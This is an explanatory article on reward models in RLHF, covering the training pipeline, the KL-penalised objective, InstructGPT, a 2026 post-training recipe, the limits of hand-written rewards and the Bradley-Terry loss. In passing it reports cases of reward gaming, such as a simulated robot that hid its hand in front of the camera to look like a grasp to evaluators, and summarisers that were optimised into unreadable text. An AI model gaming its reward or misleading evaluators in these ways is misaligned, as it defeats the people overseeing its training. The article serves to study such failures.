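# Reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: why judgements of helpfulness need a learned score

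## What does a reward model do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It is best known for its use in chatbots such as ChatGPT. People compare answers written by a language model, and a second model, called the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score answers. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

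*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems that are hard to specify. For example, most people can tell good advice from bad when they read the two side by side, but very few could write down a rule that separates them.

### From reward function to reward model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that actions with high rewards become more likely. It chooses actions according to its policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The reward function is the rule that determines each reward.

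Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that must learn to hold a room at 70°F. At first its policy switches the heater on and off at random, and the temperature swings wildly. After many attempts, the policy settles on heating when the room is cold and stopping when it is warm, because that earns more reward. This task doesn't need a reward model, since a thermometer measures the temperature and a programmer can write the reward function in one line of code.

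With a language model, the policy is the model itself, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The rest of the set-up is simpler than in most reinforcement learning. Prompts come from a fixed collection, a whole answer usually counts as one action, and each answer receives one reward at the end. Defining the reward is the hard part, because no instrument measures whether advice is good. Developers therefore train a neural network on human judgements to score an answer to a given prompt, and use that score as the reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer takes the reward as given, as part of the environment, whereas in RLHF the designer has to build it and may build it badly.

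### One prompt through the stages

Suppose a user writes: "My flatmate never washes up. How do I raise it without starting a fight?"

After pretraining, a language model has only learned to continue text, so it may not answer. It may instead add a second complaint about the flatmate or a page of forum replies. In an example from Lambert, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, continues a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It gets the name right, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, a gambling law and a convention on new varieties of plants.

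Supervised fine-tuning deals with most of this. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them. After that, the model answers the flatmate question with advice, though the advice is not necessarily good.

Next, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same question. One suggests waiting for a calm moment and offers an opening sentence. Another is a page of generic tips about communication. A third recommends piling the dirty plates on the flatmate's bed. A labeller, a person paid to judge outputs, ranks the answers from best to worst and doesn't have to give reasons.

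Developers then fit the reward model to many such rankings. They usually start from a language model and replace the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a single number. Training raises that number for the answers labellers preferred and lowers it for the ones they rejected. With invented figures, the fitted model might give the calm opening 2.1, the generic tips 0.6 and the plates −3. It can also score a fourth answer that no labeller has seen, which is why developers build it.

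In the last stage, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has long been the standard algorithm for this. It makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and those that scored worse less likely, while keeping each change small. This stage provides no correct answers to copy, so the policy learns what people want from advice only through the score.

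### The objective

Training in the last stage tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) )

Here x is a prompt from the training collection, y is an answer that the policy π writes to it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. E means the average over prompts and answers, so the first term is the policy's average score. The second term, also averaged over prompts, is a penalty for differing from the reference policy π_ref, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

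KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference policy. Each answer the policy writes has a probability under the policy and a probability under the reference policy. The KL divergence is the average, over these answers, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, large when the policy puts a lot of probability on answers that the reference policy would almost never give.

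The coefficient β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. A large β keeps the policy close to that point, and a small one lets it move further to raise its score. Suppose β is 0.02, the value in the InstructGPT work described below, and training has made each of the 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer twice as likely as before. The logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its old one is 100 × 0.69, or about 69, so the penalty is 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4. On the usual scale for these scores, a gap of 1.4 between two answers means that a labeller should prefer the higher-scoring one about four times in five. Roughly speaking, the change is worthwhile only if it improves the score by more than that.

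Training penalises the policy for moving away from the reference policy because a higher score may not mean a better answer. Labellers have mostly compared answers from models close to the reference policy, so the further the policy moves, the fewer comparisons there are to support the reward model's scores.

Best-of-N uses a reward model without reinforcement learning. The policy writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With N = 16, the user with the flatmate would see the highest-scoring of sixteen replies, and the policy would have to write sixteen times as much. The policy does not change, so any gain comes from the reward model's choice among answers the policy could already write. *Statistical rejection sampling improves preference optimization* (2024) notes that RLHF papers often call this procedure rejection sampling.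 Statisticians use that name for a different procedure.

### InstructGPT, and why people cannot score everything

The standard historical example is InstructGPT, a family of models from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict text, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with example answers. For the reward model, labellers ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts. The reinforcement learning stage used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

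Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt. A second group of labellers, who had produced none of the training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

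The reward model doesn't account for all of InstructGPT's advantage over GPT-3, because InstructGPT had also been through supervised fine-tuning. A better comparison is with the 175-billion-parameter model whose training stopped after the supervised stage, which InstructGPT beat about 73% of the time. This comes much closer to measuring what training against the score added, though the InstructGPT models' reinforcement learning also included some ordinary text prediction to keep their performance on standard language benchmarks from dropping.

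Ouyang and colleagues trained each policy on about 256,000 of its own answers, and every one needed a score. Their labellers had already produced 33,000 rankings, each covering four to nine answers, so they had read roughly 130,000 to 300,000 answers. Scoring a single training run by hand would have meant reading about that many again.

Timing is a bigger obstacle than volume. The policy wrote the answers in batches of 512 and was updated after each batch, so nobody could have scored them in advance. At one minute per answer, forty labellers would need about 13 minutes to score a batch. The 500 or so batches would take over 100 hours of continuous work from every labeller, and the computers would sit idle while they scored.

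Without a reward model, each training run would have needed 256,000 human scores, and Ouyang and colleagues trained policies of three sizes, in more than one variant. They instead used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for all of them. Once trained on human rankings, it could produce another 256,000 scores with more computing time but no more labelling. They also used it to choose among versions of the supervised model, because they found that its score predicted human preferences better than the usual measure of fit did.

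### A recipe from 2026

RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers call everything that follows pretraining "post-training", and much of it uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the output against an answer key or a set of tests. Rufus-Air, a model from Amazon with a published recipe, shows how the parts fit together. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, took an open base model with 106 billion parameters through eight stages in sequence:

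| Stage | Where the reward comes from |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | No reward: about 9 million examples to imitate |
| Reasoning | Programs that check answers to maths, science and logic problems |
| Coding | Running the code against tests |
| Instruction following | Programs where possible, otherwise a language model applying written criteria |
| General tool use | A program that checks the state of a database afterwards |
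| Coding in a terminal | The task's own tests |
| Web search | A language model comparing the final answer with a known one |
| RLHF | A learned reward model |

Chang and colleagues use the learned reward model only once, at the end of training, for what they call open-ended quality, where no program can check the answer. They put it last because they regard a learned score as the easiest kind of reward to game, and wanted to train the policy on it for as little time as possible.

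They also downloaded a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, rather than training their own, and paid for no new human labels. At each training step, the reward model scored five answers to each of 768 prompts. The version they released came from step 29, by which point it had scored about 111,000 answers. Human judgement still entered the process indirectly, through the preference data used to train the reward model.

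The stage clearly improved Rufus-Air's results on Arena-Hard v2, the benchmark it was aimed at. This benchmark uses difficult open-ended prompts and measures how often a model wins against an older one. Rufus-Air's score rose from 83% to 89% on the general prompts and from 39% to 53% on creative writing. A language model judged the contests, so these scores are not direct evidence of what people prefer. The original developer's own finished version of the same base model scores higher on creative writing, at 60%.

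In this recipe, the team carefully limited the learned score to a fairly narrow range of prompts. They tried prompts from HelpSteer3, a public dataset with more complex requests, but left them out because the reward model could not score the answers consistently. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They also kept instruction-following and tool-use prompts out of this stage because the reward model could not reliably assess whether an answer met a complicated set of constraints.

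### The claim

Lambert describes reward models as "core" to RLHF because they are the part that learns human preferences. That is hard to dispute as a description of the standard pipeline. People often add a stronger claim, that the reward model determines whether RLHF succeeds or fails. This claim has three parts, any of which could be false while the others are true.

1. The score must be learned. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness that is good enough to train on. Rufus-Air already limits the scope of this, since most of its stages manage without a learned reward model, and in two of them a general-purpose language model does some or all of the judging.
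2. The outcome depends mainly on the score, more than on the starting model, the prompts or the training algorithm. InstructGPT is weak evidence here. Its developers used the same reward model throughout, so their results show what having one added, and say little about how much a better or worse one would have changed.
3. A poor score does damage. Training against it makes answers worse, where one might have hoped that it would merely fail to improve them. The HelpSteer3 trial points this way, but it is one trial with one reward model.

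Two methods challenge the claim that judgements of helpfulness need a learned score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, with no separate reward model. The other method, which the Rufus-Air recipe uses partway through, is to write out the criteria and have a language model apply them.

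## Why is helpfulness so hard to write as a formula?

A good enough formula for helpfulness may well exist, even if nobody can write it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) argue in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that if acceptable behaviour is possible at all, some reward function makes it the best thing a system can do. One such function would reward only acceptable behaviour, but anyone writing it would first have to specify which behaviour is acceptable.

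People often recognise a good answer without being able to state the rule they are applying, and what counts as good depends on who is asking and why. Any list of measurable features also leaves something out, and a model trained to score well on the list tends to get worse at whatever it omits.

### Judging a backflip

A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) taught one to a simulated one-legged robot without defining it. A person watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. A neural network learned a reward from these choices, the robot trained on that reward, and the person then compared clips of its new attempts. After about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and flip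 again.

The team also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post announcing the work, includes the code, which amounts to this:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint power + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint power is high when the joints push hard in the direction they are already moving. Each term makes sense. Spinning backwards is most of a backflip, and the height term gives extra reward for spinning in the air. But no term covers the landing or how the whole movement looks. The robot trained on this formula managed a backflip, though OpenAI calls it "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

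This is only one stunt, and the researchers both supplied the comparisons and judged the elegance of the results. Another day's work might have produced a better formula. But the simulator outputs height and spin as numbers, so the formula only had to combine them. Someone writing a formula for helpfulness would have no such number for, say, the tact of a page of advice about a flatmate.

Hand-written terms can fall short even for something as simple as staying upright. In another of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot learned to move around, and the official reward included a bonus for staying upright. People compared clips of the robot and were asked to prefer those in which it was standing upright. The robot did better when trained on their comparisons than on comparisons that a program generated from the official reward. Christiano and colleagues tentatively suggest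 that the human judgement of "upright" guided training better than the bonus did.

### The same answer for a different person

Advice to wait for a calm moment before talking to a flatmate about the washing-up is sensible for someone who hasn't yet raised it. It is useless for someone who has already raised it three times, and it may be dangerous for someone who is afraid of the flatmate. A designer could add a condition to the formula for each case, but could never list every case.

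Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare this with a problem in law and economics, which is that people can hardly ever write a complete contract, one that states what each side owes the other in every possible circumstance. For example, an agreement to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten. People who draft contracts can't foresee everything, and covering even the cases they do foresee takes time and money. They also leave out things that matter but that no court could verify.

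On this account, reward designers have the same difficulties as people who write contracts. Nobody knows how to turn some qualities into a reward, just as no court can verify some facts that a contract might depend on. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contracts have gaps, but they work because people fill them. Suppose a firm pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. Her contract doesn't mention vases, but she walks around it because she knows from law and custom that she would be to blame for breaking it. A robot trained on a reward for each box is guided only by that reward, and would knock the vase over. Adding a penalty for breakages would not be enough, because the importance of the vase depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment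 for injured people, speed matters more than the vase, unless the vase is sacred to those people.

Even people given the same instructions can weigh the qualities of a text differently. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, someone planning a wedding worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law while they shop for a dress. One summary covered more of her worries but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed. The other was accurate but missed the general point of the post. Four labellers preferred the first and three preferred the second. The researchers chose this example because it was difficult, so it is not typical. But a formula would have to handle such cases too, and it would need to weigh coverage against accuracy in a way that was right for every post and every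 reader.

A reward model takes both the prompt and the answer as input, so its score can change with the request in a way that a fixed count of features can't. But neither the model nor the labeller has any information about circumstances that the user leaves out.

### What a list leaves out

Rewarding only the parts of helpfulness that are easy to measure tends to distort behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give two examples from economics. When a school pays teachers according to test scores, students get more test practice and less work on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to recommend repairs that the car doesn't need. Sometimes it is better not to base pay on the easy measure at all.

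Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turn this pattern into a theorem. They describe the state of the world by L attributes, and a person's true utility, U, rises with each one. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The system's proxy reward includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of those. As the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy towards the highest value that the resources allow, the attributes outside the proxy can fall, each to its own minimum.

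Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, high-quality engagement, diverse content and a healthy community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and limited resources mean that the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The designers include only the first two in the proxy because they are easier to measure. The table shows one possible course, with invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute.

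| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, raising the proxy also raises true utility. Revenue and engagement start low, so they can increase with little loss of diversity or community health. After the midpoint, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls, and the service ends up worse than it was at the start.

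The first result is that if the process settles anywhere, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. To prove this, suppose the process has settled while diversity is still above its minimum. The system could then lower diversity slightly and use the freed resources to raise revenue. That would increase the proxy, so the process could not have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. But by the main theorem, if the minimum of even one omitted attribute is low enough, optimisation eventually brings true utility down to any given level, however low, or below it. This holds for every incomplete proxy exactly when, for each level of utility, the set of states that are both possible and at least that good is compact. Loosely, compact means here that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Given some technical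 conditions, diminishing returns ensure this, meaning that each further unit of revenue adds less utility for the resources it takes. The result doesn't depend on which algorithm does the optimising.

The theorem assumes that optimisation continues without limit, that the proxy never changes, and that gains in one attribute eventually require losses in another. These are strong assumptions for language models, because training stops after a finite number of steps and a clearer answer is sometimes also more accurate. The theorem therefore describes where training on an incomplete reward leads if nobody stops it, but doesn't predict how soon the damage starts. It also applies to learned rewards if they are incomplete. A reward model reads the whole answer, so it could in principle respond to every attribute that matters, but whether a given model does is an empirical question.

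Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but it is hard to know what to hold constant. The KL penalty in RLHF roughly resembles this remedy, since it keeps the policy near its starting point without requiring anyone to list attributes.

The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each step the person rewards whatever currently matters most relative to the resources it takes, lets the system run briefly, and then reassesses. This guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in practice. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to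 score any, so rallies became very long.

### Training on word overlap

Researchers could test an incomplete reward directly on summarisation, because they already had a formula for scoring summaries, called ROUGE. It measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order.

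Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a news summarisation model in three ways. One version learned to imitate the reference summaries. Another used reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward. The third combined the two objectives. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five raters for each summary.

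| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE alone produced the highest ROUGE scores and the worst summaries. One summary, about a Formula 1 race, contains the passage "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends in stray words and full stops. It scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored about 42 despite being mostly in complete sentences. The reward didn't measure readability, which fell by more than a third. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), a later paper on the same task, omits the ROUGE-only model's scores because that model's summaries were so hard to read.

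In the last row of the table, however, adding ROUGE to imitation slightly improved both human ratings. Imitation kept the sentences readable, so rewarding word overlap was useful. A crude formula can therefore help as one part of an objective, provided that another part preserves the qualities the formula doesn't measure.

Stiennon and colleagues tested how often ROUGE and learned reward models agreed with human labellers about which of two summaries was better. When both summaries came from a model trained only to imitate human ones, ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time. When both came from a model trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with labellers 62% of the time. ROUGE falls short partly because it measures word overlap, which takes little account of how a text fits together, so shuffling a summary's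 sentences makes little difference to its score. By contrast, the larger reward model scored an original summary higher than a version with the people's roles reversed about 97% of the time.

They also compared ROUGE and the learned reward as targets, using best-of-N with up to 2,048 summaries per post. Choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner, and its best result was well below that of the learned reward. But the learned reward also had odd gaps. When the larger model compared a post's title with the same title written twice, it scored the single title higher only 58% of the time. Optimizing too strongly for a learned score also makes summaries worse, as a later section describes.

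### A word limit and a good summary

ROUGE is an approximate measure of a vague quality. Some parts of a request, by contrast, are definite enough for a program to check exactly. Lambert's *Preference Data* gives the example of a request for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. A few lines of code can check the letters, but not whether the poem is any good.

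Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe this problem in *Nemotron-Cascade*, their paper on training a family of open models at NVIDIA. Their example is a request for a summary within 300 words. A program that checks only the word count gives full marks to any summary within the limit, including a terrible one. In early experiments, using such a checker as the only reward undid some of what their models had learned from human preferences.

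The figures below are for their 8-billion-parameter "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it on a learned reward, then on that reward combined with a checker. ArenaHard, an earlier version of the benchmark used for Rufus-Air, measures general quality. In IFEval, a program checks whether answers obey explicit constraints.

| After this stage | ArenaHard | IFEval |
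|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Learned reward | 89.9 (+18.2) | 45.5 (−20.8) |
| Checker and learned reward | 86.3 (−3.6) | 83.3 (+37.8) |

Training on the learned reward greatly improved one kind of performance but badly damaged the other. Wang and colleagues partly blame the reward model, which gives high scores to qualities that people like even when these conflict with a strict constraint. A thorough answer that overruns its word limit could easily score well. They also blame the similarity between the training prompts and IFEval's. The score on IFBench, another test with checkable constraints, rose by 0.7 points in the same stage, so the damage was not general.

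For the next stage they combined the two rewards like this:

reward = 1 + sigmoid(z), if the answer meets the constraints
reward = 0, if it does not

To get z, they took the reward model's score for the answer, subtracted the average score of the eight answers sampled for the same prompt, and divided by the standard deviation of those scores. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer that meets the constraints gets 1.5 if its score is average, 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above average, and 1.27 if it is one standard deviation below. An answer that breaks a constraint gets 0, however well written it is.

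Each reward covers a gap in the other. The checker measures only whether an answer meets the constraints, and the reward model gave too little weight to constraints stated explicitly in the prompt, so the learned score was also an incomplete proxy for helpfulness. The combined formula also assumes that people find an answer worthless if it breaks a constraint. That is right for a form that cuts off text at 300 words, but probably wrong for someone who would have been happy with 310.

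The formula may not fully explain the small loss on ArenaHard. Wang and colleagues also trained a version that can answer with or without written reasoning, and ran its constraint stage only in the mode without reasoning. Its IFEval score rose by 40.3 points and its ArenaHard score fell by only 2.1.

### Why mathematics and code are different

Hand-written rewards do work very well in mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues later trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its score on AIME 2025, a competition for strong school students, rose from 72.3 to 80.2. For programming, the reward was 1 if the code passed every test and 0 otherwise. A learned reward looked like the worse choice for mathematics, because performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2% when mathematics prompts were left in the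 stage that used the reward model.

In these tasks, the standard for a correct answer is fixed in advance and is the same for everyone who asks, and a program can check it from the answer alone. The reward takes one line because somebody has already done the hard part by writing an answer key or a set of tests. Most requests for help have no such standard. Two people who ask about their flatmates, for example, may need opposite advice, and nobody has an answer key. One could wait to see whether the flatmate starts washing up, but that takes weeks, and the outcome depends on the flatmate as well as the advice.

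The problems the team threw out show how narrow the feature is. They removed proofs, because a checker that compares final answers can't verify an argument in ordinary prose, though a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. They removed multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, because a lucky guess would earn full marks. They also removed programming problems with too few tests for unusual inputs, because faulty code might pass.

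Even a correctness check misses some faults. Under the basic rule, a model could earn full marks for a right answer whose reasoning switched from English to Chinese. The team added a penalty of −1 for mixing languages, a fix they could write by hand because the fault was easy to name and easy for a program to detect. Condescension is also easy to name, but it is much harder to detect with a hand-written rule.

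### When judging is easier than doing

Even if a formula is hard to write, that doesn't by itself show that learning from human judgement will work any better. Leike and colleagues argue for learning from human judgement on two assumptions. The first is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data, much as neural networks learned to tell cats from dogs without a definition of either. The second is that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

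If both hold, people can train a system to do things they can't do themselves. No one on Christiano's team could have demonstrated a backflip in a one-legged body, and they didn't have to work out which movements made a flip succeed. They judged the results, and the reinforcement learning algorithm found the actions that led to them. Lambert applies the same idea to language models. He writes that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, and he regards this as a core intuition for why preference data works so well.

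Replacing a formula with human judgement requires that judging be easier than writing down the rule. This isn't true of adding up a thousand numbers, where the rule is trivial to write but nobody can judge the total by looking at it. It was true of the backflip, where judging took less than an hour and writing the rule took two. Helpfulness seems closer to the backflip than to the sum, although this is based on resemblance, not measurement.

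Leike and colleagues note one exception. A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so a person has to know the answer already to judge whether "yes" is right. They reply that also asking for an explanation restores the advantage, because following an explanation is usually easier than devising one. That seems right for a reader who knows enough to spot a false step, but someone without that knowledge may find a wrong explanation just as convincing as a right one.

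Judges can also be mistaken about what they see. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the evaluators. The team added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. Christiano and colleagues found that an agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level of the video game Q*bert, perhaps because the short clips were confusing to watch.

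The hardest cases are tasks too complicated for anyone to evaluate directly. Leike and colleagues propose that people first train systems on tasks they can judge, then use those systems to help judge harder tasks, and repeat. They offer this as a research direction with no guarantee of success, and it works only if the systems' help is reliable at every step. A labeller might need such help to compare three legal opinions, though not to compare three replies about the washing-up.

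## How do human comparisons become a score?

When a labeller ranks three answers, they produce an order, but reinforcement learning needs a number for every answer. To get these numbers, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score and that people usually prefer the answer with the higher score. They then train the reward model to find the scores that best explain the labellers' choices.

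### Why labellers compare answers

Labellers' scores can be inconsistent, although asking for them directly would be simpler. One labeller's 7 out of 10 may be another's 5, and a labeller who has just read several good answers may mark the next one harshly. In a comparison, the same person sees both answers at once and doesn't have to keep a scale in mind. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Their contractors took three to five seconds over a typical pair of clips, and could mark the two as equally good or impossible to compare.

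Comparisons also seem to be more reliable than grades when the judge is a language model. *QuRating* (2024), a paper on choosing training text, had GPT-3.5-turbo judge the writing style of ten documents, both by grading each from 1 to 10 and by comparing them in pairs. The comparisons scored 0.79 and the grades 0.61 on a measure of agreement with human judgements, where 1 is perfect.

Comparisons can also be easier to learn from than exact scores. Christiano and colleagues tried fitting their reward network to exact totals from each task's official reward instead of to comparisons. On simulated robotics tasks this worked much worse, probably because the totals varied so much in size. On video games neither method was consistently better.

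A bare comparison doesn't record how much better the preferred answer is. One labeller may find a reply slightly clearer than the alternative, while another finds the alternative dangerous, and both produce the same record. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for recording the strength of a preference, which it measures by asking people about their willingness to pay. It also acknowledges that annotators often don't know how to score success, even on a coarse scale.

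### The Bradley-Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It belongs to a family of models of paired comparison that *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) traces back to 1927. In the Bradley-Terry model, every item has a strength p, which is a positive number, and the probability that a judge prefers item i to item j is

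P(i preferred to j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

An answer of strength 3 therefore beats an answer of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so reward models use a score r and set p = e^r, which is always positive. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

P(i preferred to j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j)

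Here σ is the sigmoid, or logistic, function from the last section. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings used in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Suppose that, partway through training, a reward model scores the calm opening about the flatmate at 1.2 and the generic tips at 0.3. The difference is 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the calm opening about 71% of the time.

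### From probability to loss

Training adjusts the network so that the choices labellers actually made become as probable as possible under the formula. The probability of a whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices, if the choices are independent. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise. For one comparison, with y_c the chosen answer and y_r the rejected one, the loss is

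loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, in this case whether the labeller chose the first answer.

If the labeller chose the calm opening, the loss is −log 0.71, or about 0.34. If the labeller chose the generic tips, the model had given that choice a probability of only 0.29, and the loss is about 1.24. The penalty for a wrong prediction grows with the difference in scores:

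| Difference in scores | Predicted preference for the higher-scored answer | Loss if the labeller agrees | Loss if the labeller disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Each comparison pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down by equal amounts. The size of the push is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice, so the scores change most when that probability was low. If the labeller chose the calm opening, the push is 0.29, and a step size of 0.1 would move the scores from 1.2 and 0.3 to about 1.23 and 0.27. If the labeller chose the generic tips, the push is 0.71 in the opposite direction, and the scores would move to about 1.13 and 0.37.

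Suppose that 100 labellers compare the same two answers, and 71 choose the calm opening. When its score is 0.9 higher, the 71 pushes of 0.29 that widen the gap balance the 29 pushes of 0.71 that narrow it, and the scores stop moving. The size of the gap therefore reflects how often people prefer one answer to the other. If all 100 had agreed, no pushes would narrow the gap, and the scores would keep moving apart for as long as training went on. In practice, Lambert notes, developers usually go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, in which the model learns the quirks of the training examples.

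### What a score of 1.2 means

A score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Adding 10 to every score turns 1.2 and 0.3 into 11.2 and 10.3, but the difference is still 0.9, so the probability, the loss and the pushes don't change. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the amount added can be different for each prompt. If labellers only compare answers to the same prompt, their choices can't show whether a flatmate answer at 1.2 is better than a poem at 0.8.

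Developers therefore set the zero point themselves. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the example answers written by labellers averaged zero. Developers could also ask labellers to compare answers to different prompts, which would put the scores for those prompts on a common scale. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory allows this. It also argues that the answers in such pairs usually differ more in quality, which makes the pairs easier to label correctly.

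Scores from a trained model may still be roughly comparable between prompts, since one network produces them all. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of open chat models, reports a test in which people rated answers from 1 to 7, with three ratings for each answer. The reward models' average scores followed the ratings well. This is encouraging, but the Bradley-Terry loss does not guarantee the same result for other models.

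Doubling the scores raises the difference from 0.9 to 1.8 and the predicted preference from 71% to 86%, so the data do determine the size of a unit. A difference of 1 always stands for a preference of about 73%.

### The network that produces the score

A language model turns the text it has read into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses the list to predict the next token. In the usual reward model, a small final layer multiplies each number in the list by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is the score. Lambert explains that developers often take the hidden state at the last token, by which point the network has read the whole prompt and answer. (Generative reward models, which write out a judgement first, come up in a later section.)

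Pretraining has already taught the network English. The 33,000 rankings behind InstructGPT would be far too few for that. To predict text well, a language model has to pick up on the difference between advice and complaint, or polite and rude, and its hidden states reflect these differences. "Wait until you're both relaxed" and "pick a quiet evening" have no words in common, but their hidden states are likely to be similar, so when a comparison raises the score of an answer containing the first phrase, it tends to raise the score of an answer containing the second. The labellers' choices mainly have to teach the network which of the differences it already represents make an answer better.

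This is why a reward model can, up to a point, judge answers unlike any in its training data. *Llama 2* reports that larger reward models were generally more accurate than smaller ones trained on the same amount of preference data. That fits the explanation, since larger models usually learn more in pretraining, though they differ in other ways too. *Llama 2* also notes that accuracy can drop quickly when the policy starts writing new kinds of answer. Meta therefore collected new comparisons every week using its latest chat models, over 1.4 million in total. A reward model may also pick the best answer but rank answers inconsistently across paraphrases, a weakness that the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) tests for.

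Developers have built reward models from different versions of the language model. Ouyang and colleagues used a version trained with supervised fine-tuning. Meta started its Llama 2 reward models from versions of the chat model, so that both would have the same knowledge. A reward model that had learned less than the chat model might fail to detect made-up facts and reward them.

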